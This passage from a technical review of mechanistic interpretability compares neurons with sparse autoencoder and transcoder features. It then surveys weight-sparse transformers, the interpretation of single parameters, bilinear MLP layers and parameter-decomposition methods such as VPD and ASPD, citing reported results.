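| Ten neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.81 | 16% / 24% |
| Neurons of an untrained network | 0.68 | 0.66 | 100% / 100% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer only a limited advantage. The advantage is larger than the gap of 0.07 makes it appear, because even the meaningless neurons of an untrained network score well on this test. Gemma's neurons beat that baseline by 0.03, and its SAE features beat it by 0.10.

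Keeping only ten neurons per token nearly closes the gap, but those ten explain just 16% to 24% of the variance, so the easily described part of the neurons' activity is a small part of what the layer does. Oikarinen and Weng found something similar in an image network, where a neuron's top examples accounted for little of its total effect.

The other tests gave mixed results. SAEs sometimes split a simple concept, such as "words starting with S", over several features, while neurons almost never did. SAEs were better at separating two associated concepts, such as gender and profession, scoring 0.17 and 0.22 against 0.04 and 0.05 for neurons. However, Ye and colleagues call that test highly unstable. Neither method could reliably change one fact about an entity, such as a country's capital.

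One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind from Gemma without knowing which kind each unit was. The researcher found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. The transcoder's advantage came mostly from surface patterns, such as a particular word. With one rater and samples this small, the results can't rule out a moderate difference between neurons and SAE features, but they show no sign of the large difference reported for Claude 3 Sonnet.

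Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits are about as sparse as SAE circuits, and they argue that every new method for learning features should be compared with neurons. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

It remains unclear whether learned features are in the model itself. For each of 16,384 transcoder features, Ye and colleagues looked for the neuron whose output weights matched it best. They found a match with a cosine above 0.9 for 527 features (3%) and no match above 0.3 for 66%. The transcoder may have separated real features that the neurons mix together, or it may have produced features that the model doesn't have.

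A low cosine doesn't settle this. A feature spread equally over 12 neurons with perpendicular output weights has a cosine of 0.29 with each, so a real feature in superposition could easily count as unmatched. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives more reason for suspicion. It describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise" and reports that the features that change between training runs are concentrated outside this group. A feature that appears only with certain random starting weights is harder to regard as part of the model. Even so, the paper accepts that learned features score higher than neurons on standard tests, and it tries to explain the gap.

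### Networks trained with few connections

Another option is to train a network whose neurons are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many entries of the residual stream.

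The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

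The circuit for closing strings needs only two neurons, one attention head and nine connections:

1. One neuron in the first MLP block is active on any opening quotation mark.
2. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

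A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the previous tokens. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket among ten. This explanation predicts that the model will treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting the examples that suggested it.

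Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. In harder tasks, some neurons still had several functions. The researchers hope people will eventually be able to find circuits from the weights alone, but this looks realistic only for the simplest circuits. The components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those of the bracket circuit have at least 283.

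Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an ordinary four-layer model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second such experiment had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

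### Can anyone interpret a single weight?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) went further and tried to describe individual MLP weights. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program that picks out such tokens. For example, zeroing one weight changed predictions mostly near speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

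To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, that recovers only 10%. A description passed if the first figure was at least 75%, the second was at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of all tokens. The last column of the table counts only weights whose descriptions reliably passed on ten new sets of text.

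| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share the same architecture and training text. Sparsity made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable description. The results for the dense models fit the three-feature example, where a weight had little meaning without its neighbours. But even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

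### Layers without an activation function

A bilinear layer is the gated layer without an activation function from Shazeer's comparison. Multiplying out a neuron's two weighted sums, (p · x)(q · x), gives one weight for each pair of inputs. For any chosen output direction, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, collect these weights in a symmetric matrix, which lets them rewrite the output exactly as

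output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

This approach uses the matrix's eigenvectors, v₁, v₂ and so on, as its units. They are directions in the layer's input, at right angles to one another. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on give their strengths and signs.

For example, a neuron with p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1) computes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For the input (1, 0), the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. For (1, 1), they are 1 and 0. So the neuron detects "and" by combining two directions with opposite signs.

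Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model of 33 million weights trained on children's stories. One feature of a layer's output promotes words such as "good" when a word such as "not" occurs in a negative context. Two eigenvectors, with strengths of 0.62 and −0.66, dominate it. A sentiment feature alone activates both about equally, so their effects cancel, but adding a negation strongly activates the positive one. Predictions from the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. The researchers picked this example by hand. However, in three models of up to 335 million weights, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only tokens on which the feature was active.

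For a small classifier of handwritten digits, this analysis needs only the weights, because each digit's output supplies a direction. The strongest eigenvectors looked like pieces of the digits, and keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by 0.01%. In the language models, the output directions came from SAEs, so the method still depended on activations, and any errors in the SAEs could affect its results.

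Bilinear layers reduce performance far less than sparse weights do. In a small language model, SwiGLU layers needed 6% less training data than bilinear layers to reach the same loss, but the difference almost disappeared when both models trained for the same time. Pearce and colleagues also converted the SwiGLU layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to bilinear layers by gradually removing the activation function during further training. This raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with further training alone.

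Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to remove the bilinear layer's remaining disadvantage in loss by adding an activation function. On children's stories, the loss was 1.902 with the added function, 1.904 with SwiGLU and 1.907 with a plain bilinear layer. These differences are too small to show much, especially in a four-layer model with a stream of only 128 numbers. With the added function, the eigenvector formula is also no longer exact.

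### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary trained models and takes parts of the weight matrices as its units. Each part has an input vector v and an output vector u, and turns an input x into (v · x)u. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements: the parts must add up to the model's weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple.

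The weights alone can't determine how to split a matrix into parts. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. It can also be split into a part that reads and writes along (1, 1) and a part that does so along (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If the activations always point along (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split needs only one part per input while the first needs two, which is a reason to prefer the second.

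Bushnaq and colleagues added a stricter requirement in their method, VPD. Removing any combination of the parts that VPD counts as unnecessary for an input must leave the output unchanged, and training searches for the combinations whose removal changes it most. This helps when parts back each other up, like the two neurons in an earlier example that could each keep a third one off. The third neuron stays off if either one is removed, but not if both are, so VPD can't count both as unnecessary.

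*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. It reports a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieved, with similar interpretability. It also uses the parts VPD found to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions. VPD has more difficulty with computations that are always running. A comment on the paper's LessWrong linkpost concedes that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token.

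*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations more directly. Its method, ASPD, learns features of the activations and parts of the weights together. Each feature switches one part on or off, and the active parts must reproduce the weight matrix's output.

They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

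| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a set of weight parts | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD scored at or near chance on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues think this is because VPD learns partly from the model's final output, which is many layers away from the matrix. They ran the method themselves on models much larger than the one it was developed for, so its developers might get better results.

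Cao and colleagues also split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. In the MLP block of layer 7, part 2,535 of the input matrix reads features for news organisations and is active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox. Its strongest connection is to part 3,885 of the output matrix, which writes to features for news, papers and tabloids. The block therefore seems to turn particular news organisations into news in general. They calculated the strength of a connection by multiplying how strongly the two parts are active together by the dot product of what one writes and what the other reads. This is much like calculating a neuron's contribution, except that each part can involve many neurons.

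The example is plausible, but a strong connection between two parts doesn't prove that the model relies on it. The paper has better evidence for a mechanism in one attention head, where removing two parts from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern they were supposed to produce. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the ASPD parts linked to a feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, while removing VPD's parts was no more selective than removing random ones.

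ASPD gives up some of what made parameter decomposition attractive, because its training doesn't require the parts to add up to the original matrix or the inactive ones to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's versions of these requirements and found that they had mixed or negative effects. Without them, the parts have to match what the matrix does on the training text but can differ from it on other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues' objection to transcoders therefore partly applies to ASPD, and Cao and colleagues treat the transcoder as a special case of their approach.
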